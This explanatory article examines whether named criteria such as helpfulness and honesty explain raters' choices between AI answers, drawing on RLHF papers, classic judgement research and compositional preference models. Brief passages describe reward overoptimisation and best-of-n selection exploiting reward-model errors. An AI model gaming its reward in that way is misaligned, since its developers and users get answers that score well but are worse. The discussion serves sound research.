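# Can a short list of named criteria explain human preferences between AI responses?

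## What it means to explain a preference by named criteria

To learn what a good answer looks like, developers of AI assistants ask people to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, they adjust a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage) to produce more of the kind of answer people pick. Each choice is called a preference judgement, and the person who makes it is a rater, whether a paid annotator or a member of the public who votes on a website.

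A preference judgement shows which answer a rater chose but not why. To explain the choice, researchers often use a short list of criteria with plain names, such as helpfulness, honesty or level of detail, and assume that raters' choices follow from how the two answers compare on them. Researchers who fix this list before looking at the data adopt a prior over criteria, which is an assumption about which criteria can affect preference and how strongly. The assumption is convenient because people can read and argue about a list of ten words, which they can't do with a neural network. Whether it holds depends partly on what "explain" means.

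### How raters' choices become a reward model

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. Contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Rankings are a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point to limit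 overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a more conversational set-up at Anthropic, another AI developer. Crowdworkers hired through online platforms chatted with a model. At each turn, they picked one of two candidate replies to continue with and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

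The choice of rating scale affects the data. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts Anthropic's early eight-point scale, which had no neutral option, with the five-point scale of public voting sites, where a rater can call the answers about equal. The eight-point scale therefore records a winner even when the rater has no real preference.

### Where "helpful, honest and harmless" came from

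The best-known short list of criteria comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), also at Anthropic. They defined an AI system as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of confidence and is candid about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination and refuses to help with dangerous acts, though the researchers expected people and cultures to differ on what is harmful.

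The researchers chose "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because the words are "simple and memorable, and seem to capture the majority of what we want". They concede in an appendix that the list has no deep structure. If failing to help someone counts as harming them, helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing, but the researchers kept both because active harm is easier to tell apart from a missing benefit in practice. Honesty also reduces to the other two, because an assistant that served people's interests would be honest if people value honesty. They listed it separately because it seemed important enough to deserve its own attention. They also considered a fourth word, "handleable", for a system that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. On their account, the choice of criteria depends on which behaviours it is useful to watch.

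This definition of a good assistant did not come from an analysis of raters' choices. When Bai and colleagues used the words in a rating task a few months later, they mostly let crowdworkers decide what they meant. Raters picked the more helpful and honest reply for one dataset, while for the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if, say, refusals tend to be judged both less helpful and less harmful. So even within one company's data, how much a criterion counts depends on what raters are asked to decide.

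### The Bradley-Terry model and its version with named features

To get from pairwise choices to scores, reward modelling relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

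The formula follows from a simple model of a rater, described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). The rater has a hidden utility for each answer. When the rater chooses, random noise from a lopsided bell-shaped distribution (the Gumbel) is added to each utility, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry probability.

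In a black-box reward model, r comes from a network that reads the whole text and can respond to anything in it. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, instead wrote the score as a weighted sum of features. A feature is the measured value of a criterion for a given answer, and its weight says how strongly it raises or lowers the chance that raters prefer the answer. The model becomes

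P(A beats B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

where each d is A's value on a feature minus B's, and each w is a weight that the researcher estimates from the ratings by logistic regression.

In an invented example, answers A and B differ on three features, each measured in units of its standard deviation. A is somewhat more helpful than B, clearly less honest, and longer.

| Feature | Weight | Difference (A − B) | Contribution |
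|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Length | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Sum | | | +0.2 |

The logistic function of 0.2 is about 0.55, so the model predicts that A is slightly more likely to win. Now suppose the researcher never thought of length. Omitting a criterion is equivalent to fixing its weight at zero, so the sum falls to −0.1, the probability falls to about 0.475, and the predicted winner becomes B. Leaving out length reversed the prediction even though length had the smallest weight of the three. In a real study, the researcher would re-estimate the other weights without length, and they would shift to absorb part of its effect.

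### Predicting choices, describing them, and setting a standard

Three claims are easy to confuse when a model with ten named criteria fits a set of ratings well: that the criteria predict what people choose, that they describe how people choose, and that developers should train AI systems on them. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Prediction is the easiest to test. One can fit the weights on some of the judgements and count how often the model's predictions match the raters' choices in the rest. A stricter test uses new raters. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters, so most of what they had learned carried over. One can also check the predicted probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements was very well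 calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer an 80% chance of winning, for example, that answer won about 80% of the time.

Some studies report AUC, the area under the ROC curve, instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. It suits yes-or-no questions where positive cases may be rare. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) treats a small gap between the scores of a pair of answers as a sign that raters will disagree about them. The AUC is the chance that a random pair that divided raters has a smaller gap than a random pair that didn't.

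None of this shows how raters reach their choices. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so a weight on "detail" may actually reflect a preference for length, and the model would predict equally well under either name. Better evidence comes from changing one property of an answer while holding the others fixed and seeing whether raters' choices change. Asking raters for their reasons also helps, though people can be wrong about those. Go and colleagues define a weight as a feature's importance for predicting judgements, and a good fit supports that interpretation. But they also describe their features as "believed to underlie the human preference judgement", which is a claim about the raters' minds.

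A criterion can predict raters' choices even when its name misdescribes what they do. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest replies, but the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A model with a criterion called "cites sources" might predict these choices very well. Someone who took its weights as a description of the raters would conclude that they value evidence, even though they had apparently not clicked on the links.

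A perfect description of raters also doesn't settle what a system should learn from them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, warned that testing a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows only that the model fits those raters' judgements. The judgements may still miss what matters. Ouyang and colleagues acted on a similar distinction. They put helpfulness to the user first in training, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers really cared about those.

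Raters can also miss differences in quality. Askell and colleagues found that raters barely distinguished a model with 13 billion parameters from one with 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the raters' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. The choice of a training standard therefore depends on independent checks of whether the trained system's statements are true and whether its advice hurts anyone, and on an argument about whose interests count. Askell and colleagues left that argument open, including whether alignment should track people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing.

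Even if the raters' choices were the right target, a reward model that predicts them well on a benchmark may do worse in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model to whatever the language model currently produces, and those answers can differ greatly from the ones in the benchmark.

### The noise ceiling

No model can predict every choice, because raters disagree. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach given that disagreement, and an accuracy such as 70% is hard to interpret without it.

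Researchers usually report agreement: the chance that two randomly chosen raters pick the same answer, which is how *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it. Agreement is lower than the ceiling. Suppose that on every pair of answers each rater picks the majority answer with probability p, independently of the others. A perfect predictor always names the majority answer and matches a given rater with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick the majority answer or both pick the minority one:

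agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a is the agreement rate, solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. With 63% agreement, p is about 0.75. A model that scored 75% on such data could not improve further, and it would match raters more often than they match each other. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

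The calculation treats each label as a random draw from one population's preferences, an assumption that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls widespread and often unconscious. It also assumes p is the same for every pair, which is false. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the same dataset, one on which raters split 11 to 11 and one on which they agreed unanimously. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that p approaches 0.5 as two answers' scores get closer.

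The ceiling is lower when p varies across pairs. Agreement of 63% could also arise if raters were unanimous on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the other 74%. The best possible accuracy would then be 26% plus half of 74%, or 63%, the same as the agreement rate. For any mixture of pairs, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the higher value given by the formula.

The table applies this to the two datasets already described and three others. The first is OpenAI's summarisation data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The second, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), contains 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. The third is *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose annotators judged legal answers guided by a rubric, or written list of criteria. The ranges are calculated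 from the published agreement rates.

| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 63–75% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 72–83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 73–84% |
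| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out raters with each other | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators in a double-blind check | about 80% | 80–89% |

The 63% figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If the two groups want different things, crowdworkers may agree with one another more than 63% of the time, and the upper limit on how accurately their preferences can be predicted would be higher.

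These ranges are wide enough to change how one interprets a result. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This conclusion is right only if the experts' disagreements are close to coin tosses. At the other end of the range, the model is 17 points below the upper bound.

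Collecting several votes per pair helps narrow the range for the ceiling. In the summarisation data, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. If p were the same for every pair, and for researchers and raters, agreement should have risen to about 78%, whereas if every disagreement were a coin toss, it should not have risen at all. The ceiling for that dataset is therefore probably nearer the top of its range.

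Small panels can overstate agreement, though. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of judgements about graphic design, had five raters vote on each pair and estimated one ceiling, 0.741, as the average share of votes on the winning side. Five raters choosing at random would average about 0.69 on that measure, since one side always gets at least three of the five votes.

The ceiling also depends on the annotators' instructions and the subject matter. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, improved its instructions to annotators, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The experts who judged research reports agreed more on law than on the arts. Raw accuracies from different domains are therefore hard to compare. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the human winner in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 71.5%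 of miscellaneous ones, and some of that difference may come from the raters.

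## Clinicians' judgements and the linear models that predicted them

Psychologists fitted weights to named criteria long before AI responses existed. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later US Vice-President, suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). By the 1960s, researchers at the Oregon Research Institute were using linear models to study how clinical psychologists turned test scores into a diagnosis.

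The clinicians' tasks were simpler than comparing two pieces of text. Each clinician received only a fixed set of numbers, called cues, about each case. The researchers therefore knew all the information about the case that could have affected the judgement. Nobody can claim that a list such as helpfulness, honesty and level of detail covers everything in a response that could affect a rater's preference. This makes the clinical studies an easy test for named criteria. If a well-fitting model doesn't reveal how people judge from a few known cues, it won't reveal how they judge whole answers.

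### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every patient from those scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, so simply adding them up should work badly.

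For each clinician, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. He called the resulting weights, one per score, the clinician's model. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the models. On average, a model's predictions correlated 0.77 with the ratings of the clinician it was fitted to, so a weighted sum of the scores accounted for about 59% of the variation in the ratings.

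Goldberg then compared the clinicians and models with the actual diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnosis, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons, so their advantage did not come only from being tested on the cases used to build them.

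A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on two days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The formula also loses something, namely any valid reasoning that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

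Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the clinician's model (0.77). Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46). G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions (0.68). C is the correlation between what the first formula leaves unexplained in the ratings and what the second leaves unexplained in the diagnoses (0.08). The accuracy of the clinician's model is G × Rₑ, or 0.31.

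With these averages, the first term comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. By departing from their own formulas, the clinicians lost about 0.07 in accuracy and gained back about 0.05. So some of the departures reflected useful reasoning that the linear models missed, even though the models were more accurate overall.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removed most of the inconsistency, and modelling then no longer had an advantage. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of that average correlated 0.33. Neither method removes errors that judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing, warning that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of them will use it wrongly too.

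### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Goldberg thought it "probably somewhat inappropriate" to use such models to explain how clinicians combine cues. The reason comes from Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Hoffman borrowed "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct and useful for many predictions, but it doesn't specify the structure. Hoffman argued that a mathematical model of a judge is incomplete in the same way, because it can reproduce the judgements without showing how the judge reached them.

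In his example, X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two positive cues. √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are always equal when X and Y are positive. No set of ratings could therefore show whether the judge adds the cues or squares, multiplies and takes a root.

Different rules give identical results only in special cases, but even quite different rules can give nearly identical ones. Dawes describes an experiment in which researchers assigned values to ellipses according to size, eccentricity and greyness. They multiplied the three properties in pairs and added the products, so the effect of each property depended on the others. A plain sum of the three properties nevertheless correlated 0.97 with the assigned values. Someone who saw only that correlation might well conclude, wrongly, that the researchers had simply added the properties.

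A regression can also give weight to a cue that the judge never used. In another of Hoffman's examples, one cue correlates 0.4 with the judgements. A second cue has no correlation with them but correlates 0.71 with the first. The regression gives the two cues weights of 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman points out that the second weight would be the same if the judge had never seen the second cue. He proposed calculating each cue's share by multiplying its weight by its correlation with the judgements and dividing by the squared correlation of the whole model. The second cue's share is then zero. These shares better summarise what predicts the judgements, but they are still computed from correlations and can't show what the judge was thinking.

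Hoffman's most detailed case was a counselling psychologist, "D", who rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. D said that a high rating generally required at least two of three key scores to be well above average. D also considered four other scores in pairs, and counted one pair only if both scores were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula with products of paired scores and extra emphasis on extreme values. The formula correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while an ordinary weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against generalising from one person. His formula was only one way to translate D's description, and a more faithful one might have done better.

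Other studies did find the kind of interaction D described. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and for both, the effect of one factor depended substantially on others. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the Meehl data that Goldberg had used. Models that accounted for the scatter in a patient's scores fitted the clinicians' ratings better than the linear model did. So the clinicians may have been partly right that they were reading patterns. This had been hard to see because a linear model predicted most of their judgements.

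### Why very different weights can predict almost equally well

Even if judges do add up their cues, a good fit may be weak evidence of how much each cue counts. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested how much the weights mattered by replacing them with random ones. They drew 10,000 sets of weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue pushed the prediction in the right direction. For Goldberg's patients, the random models' predictions correlated 0.30 with the diagnosis on average, against 0.31 for the models of the clinicians. Equal weights did better than both, at 0.34. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, the correlations were 0.50 for the models of the judges, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.

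Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that near the best set of weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. The effect is stronger when the cues are positively correlated. A case that scores high on one cue then tends to score high on the others, so shifting weight between cues changes the predictions less.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two models predict raters' choices between two AI answers from the differences in helpfulness (x) and honesty (y), both in standard units. Model A scores the difference between the answers as 2x + y, so helpfulness counts twice as much as honesty. Model B swaps the weights and uses x + 2y. If x and y have correlation r, the two models' scores have correlation (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). Suppose raters follow model A, with enough random noise that it predicts 75% of their choices. The table shows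 how well model B would predict those choices, assuming the differences and the noise follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

| Correlation between x and y | Correlation between the models' scores | Pairs on which A and B pick the same winner | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 75% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% | 75% | 73% |
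| 0.8 | 0.98 | 93% | 75% | 74% |

When helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.5, a model that gets their relative importance backwards loses only about two percentage points of accuracy, a difference that a small test set could easily fail to show. This model and one with the correct weights disagree mostly on pairs where neither answer has a clear advantage, and raters' choices on those pairs are close to random.

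In the negative row, by contrast, more helpful answers tend to be less honest, so raters have to trade one quality against the other, and researchers can infer from their choices which matters more. Researchers who want to learn the weights therefore need pairs in which the criteria conflict. Good qualities tend to occur together in ordinary answers, so a sample of such answers is enough for predicting raters' choices but poor for working out what raters care about.

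A linear model that fits well can therefore predict a judge's decisions, but it does not show whether the judge used the named cues, gave them those weights, or added them up.

A list of criteria may be a sensible standard even if it describes nobody's reasoning. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and measuring the relevant cues but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

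People can also settle on criteria and weights without fitting them to anyone's choices. When Denver was arguing over new police ammunition in the 1970s, the judgement researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties of a bullet mattered. The policymakers named its ability to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each property. The city council accepted the bullet this method selected. According to Dawes, it was more effective than the existing one and less likely to cause injury.

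### Whether judges know their own weights

Ratings alone can't settle how a judge decides, so Hoffman also asked the judges. He had them divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each had mattered, then compared the points with the weights he had fitted. He reports results for two people who each judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues. Both repeated the task some days later, which let Hoffman estimate how much of the variation in their ratings was noise. After he allowed for that noise, a linear model explained essentially all the variation in Judge 15's ratings but left about 18% of the variation in Judge 18's unexplained. Even so, Judge 18's points matched the fitted weights closely, and Judge 15's matched them less well.

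Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the wider field in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971), when the field had already produced several hundred studies. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (1978), John and Edwards summarised the literature of the period as suggesting that stated weights were usually poor.

Nisbett and Wilson made a broader case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known demonstration, shoppers were asked to choose the best-quality pair from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by citing a plausible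 cause rather than by observing what influenced them. A list of criteria taken from the shoppers' explanations would have included properties of the stockings but not their position.

John and Edwards thought this pessimism was out of date, at least for weights. They designed a test in which they knew the true weights. Students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and saw the "true" price after each estimate. In the first experiment, that price came from a formula with weights of 200 for cut, 50 for colour, 100 for clarity and 400 for carat weight, plus a constant and a little noise. The students then said how important each attribute was. Across two experiments with 17 students, prices calculated from their stated weights closely matched prices calculated from the true weights. John and Edwards called this strong evidence that people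 are aware of their cognitive processes.

John and Edwards also tried to avoid the flat maximum problem. An earlier study had found stated weights to be accurate, but its cues were so strongly correlated that almost any weights would have looked accurate. In their first experiment, they made the four attributes independent.

Their conclusion still goes further than the result. A student who says that carat weight matters most has learned what makes a diamond expensive, but may not know how they made their own estimates. The better test of self-knowledge compares the stated weights with the student's own estimates. In the second half of the first experiment, predictions from the stated ratios had a median correlation of 0.70 with those estimates, compared with 0.80 for predictions from fitted weights. For three of the nine students, the stated weights did not match the weights they had been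 using. So most of the students had some insight into their own judgements, but a regression on their estimates predicted those judgements better than their stated weights did.

Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), offered a way to reconcile such findings by arguing that accuracy depends on what people have to report and when. People who think aloud during a task can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but those who must explain afterwards why they chose something, or how they choose in general, may have to infer the answer. The stocking shoppers couldn't have recalled the influence of position if they had never attended to it. By this standard, sharing out 100 points after the last case is a weak method, and so is asking AI raters to write down their criteria without reference to a particular choice. An explanation written straight after each choice is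 closer to the judgement, though a rater can still give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

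## Compositional preference models: thirteen criteria chosen in advance

Goldberg used the 11 scores that all his clinicians worked from as the cues in his regressions. An AI system's answers don't come with scores, so researchers who want to fit the same kind of model to these answers must first choose criteria and find a way to measure them. Go and colleagues chose 13 criteria in advance, had a language model score every answer on each one, and used logistic regression to find the weights. They called the result a compositional preference model because it combines several narrower judgements into an overall one.

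"Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs" criticizes black-box reward models on two grounds. Such a model can fit accidental patterns in the ratings, which a system trained with it may then exploit. It also returns a single score, so a person checking it can't easily tell what raised or lowered that score.

### From an answer to a score

Eight of the criteria are virtues: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factual accuracy, ease of understanding, relevance, readability and enough detail. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences. Go and colleagues also included the length of each answer as a 14th feature, which they found useful on one of their datasets.

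A language model gives a score from 1 to 10 for each criterion, using a separate prompt that contains the conversation but not the other criteria. Go and colleagues built one version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and another with Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

They then standardised the scores, so a value of 1 on any criterion means one standard deviation above the average answer in the training data. Finally, they fitted the weights by logistic regression on the differences in standardised scores between the paired answers.

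The paper illustrates the arithmetic with an example in which a user asks what they can create with the Java programming language. One answer says that Java is for making applications that run on a computer, and the other says only "Robots". The paper gives the GPT-3.5 scores for five of the features.

| Feature | Weight | "Applications" answer | "Robots" answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
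| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.00 |

The unrounded contributions add up to 0.93. The model would give the longer answer about a 72% chance of winning based on these five features alone.

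### What the list rules out

Go and colleagues say their approach gives reward models "priors about which features determine human preferences". In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assumption about how plausible each value of a weight is before seeing the data. The compositional model fixes the weight of any criterion not on its list, such as politeness, at zero, and no number of comparisons won by the politer answer can change it.

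The prior on the 14 listed features is much softer. It comes from regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The regression looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ log σ(w · d) + λ × penalty

Here d is the list of feature differences between the chosen and the rejected answer, and w · d is their weighted sum. The first term is large when the weights predict the raters' choices badly. The penalty is the sum of either the squared weights (L2) or their absolute values (L1), and λ sets its strength. An L2 penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. An L1 penalty corresponds to a sharper peak at zero and can remove a criterion altogether. Go and colleagues chose the penalty type and λ by repeatedly fitting the model on four-fifths of the training data and testing it on the remaining fifth.

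The first term grows with every comparison, while the penalty does not, so enough data will outweigh the soft prior. But no amount of data can correct the omission of politeness. The formula also assumes that the criteria's effects add together and that each weight is the same for every request, so it cannot represent interactions like the ones Slovic found in his stockbrokers.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), a paper on reward models that adapt to different users, makes the related objection that models built on annotated attributes or predefined groups require costly annotation and can personalise only along dimensions of preference that are already known.

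The list is less restrictive than it looks because it includes helpfulness. A language model that scores helpfulness can take politeness, humour or almost anything else into account, so a property with no weight of its own may still affect the total. This helps prediction but weakens the explanation. The raters in these datasets were already choosing the more helpful answer, so it isn't very informative to learn that they prefer answers that score high on helpfulness.

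### Why agreement between two fits says little about the list

Go and colleagues drew 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, split each sample into halves of 10,000, and fitted a separate model to each half. The first dataset, HH-RLHF, is the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues collected. The second, SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), contains pairs of human-written replies to Reddit posts.

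Go and colleagues compared the two models using best-of-n sampling, in which a small language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n rises, it becomes more likely that one of the answers scores well because of an error in the reward model. They picked answers with the first model and then scored them with the second.

Go and colleagues also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL into a standard reward model for comparison. As n rose to 256, the gap between the two fits widened with the standard model but stayed much smaller with the compositional models. The GPT-3.5 version was tested only up to n = 16 because of computing costs. When they varied the amount of training data, compositional models fitted to different data agreed closely once each had more than about 500 comparisons. The standard models agreed poorly, especially when data was scarce.

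These results show that the compositional model has low variance, meaning that it depends little on which comparisons happened to be in the sample. A model with the wrong criteria can also have low variance, so the results don't show that the list is right. Suppose a reward model had length as its only feature. As long as both halves of the data favoured longer answers, the two fits would rank every set of answers identically, and both would pick the longest one. Dawes's equal weights would do even better on this test, since nobody fits them to data.

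### The synthetic gold standard

A better test compares the model with a standard that doesn't depend on the list. Go and colleagues treated the scores of two existing reward models as the truth. Other developers had trained these "gold" models on larger collections of ratings. Go and colleagues used the gold models to label the comparisons, and trained each type of reward model on those labels. They then used each new model to pick the best of n answers, and checked for overoptimisation by comparing its scores with the gold scores.

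The table gives the rank correlation between the two average scores across different values of n. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rose together throughout.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On SHP, stronger selection with the standard model had almost no consistent effect on the gold score. The gold models take the whole text as input and could have rewarded properties outside the 14 features, so this is evidence that the features capture a good part of what those models reward.

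The GPT-3.5 figures are less impressive than they look, because they again stop at n = 16. The usual measure of how far best-of-n selection moves answers from a model's normal output is log n − (n − 1)/n. It equals 1.8 at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256, so the GPT-3.5 version was tested under much milder selection pressure. The gold raters were also networks with their own quirks, so this test can't detect anything people care about that those networks never learned.

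### Win rates, and who did the judging

Go and colleagues also asked whether the selected answers were better. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a judge compared that pick with another of the 16, chosen at random. The judge was Claude 2, an Anthropic language model that stood in for human raters.

| How the answer was picked | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
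| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Existing reward model trained on more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

The two Flan-T5 rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same language model and the same ratings. On HH-RLHF, the compositional version does clearly better. On SHP, the difference is 0.016, well within the standard errors of about 0.04. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial.

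The judge's instructions may have favoured the compositional models. Go and colleagues used Claude as the judge because GPT-3.5 had also scored the features. But the prompt told Claude to rate the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and all four have counterparts on the list of 13 criteria. The win rates therefore partly reflect the overlap between the criteria used to select the answers and those used to judge them. Human raters without these instructions might have weighed other qualities.

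It's also doubtful how much of the gain came from splitting the judgement into parts. When Go and colleagues kept only the helpfulness score from Flan-T5, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707. With a single feature, only the sign of its weight affects which answer ranks higher, so the human ratings determined only whether a higher helpfulness score counted for or against an answer. Yet this one feature accounts for about three-quarters of the compositional model's lead over the standard one. The win rate was 0.754 with six features and 0.742 with all 14, but these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

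Go and colleagues suggest that 10,000 comparisons may have been too few to train a standard reward model well, while a prompted language model can draw on what it has already learned. The last row of the table fits that explanation, since a black-box model trained on more data did about as well on HH-RLHF as the best compositional one. Prior knowledge may therefore help most when ratings are scarce.

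### A criterion with a misleading name

In the Flan-T5 version fitted to HH-RLHF, the feature with the largest weight (0.420) is called "fail-to-consider-context". Its scale runs opposite to its name. In the prompts in the paper's appendix, a score of 1 means that the reply fails to consider the context, and 10 means that it takes the context into account. The positive weight therefore means that raters tend to prefer replies that consider the context, as one would expect. The other four faults are scored the same way, so an unbiased reply gets a 10 for "biased".

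The reversed scale explains the sign of the weight but not its size. When GPT-3.5 did the scoring, the same feature had a weight of only 0.043.

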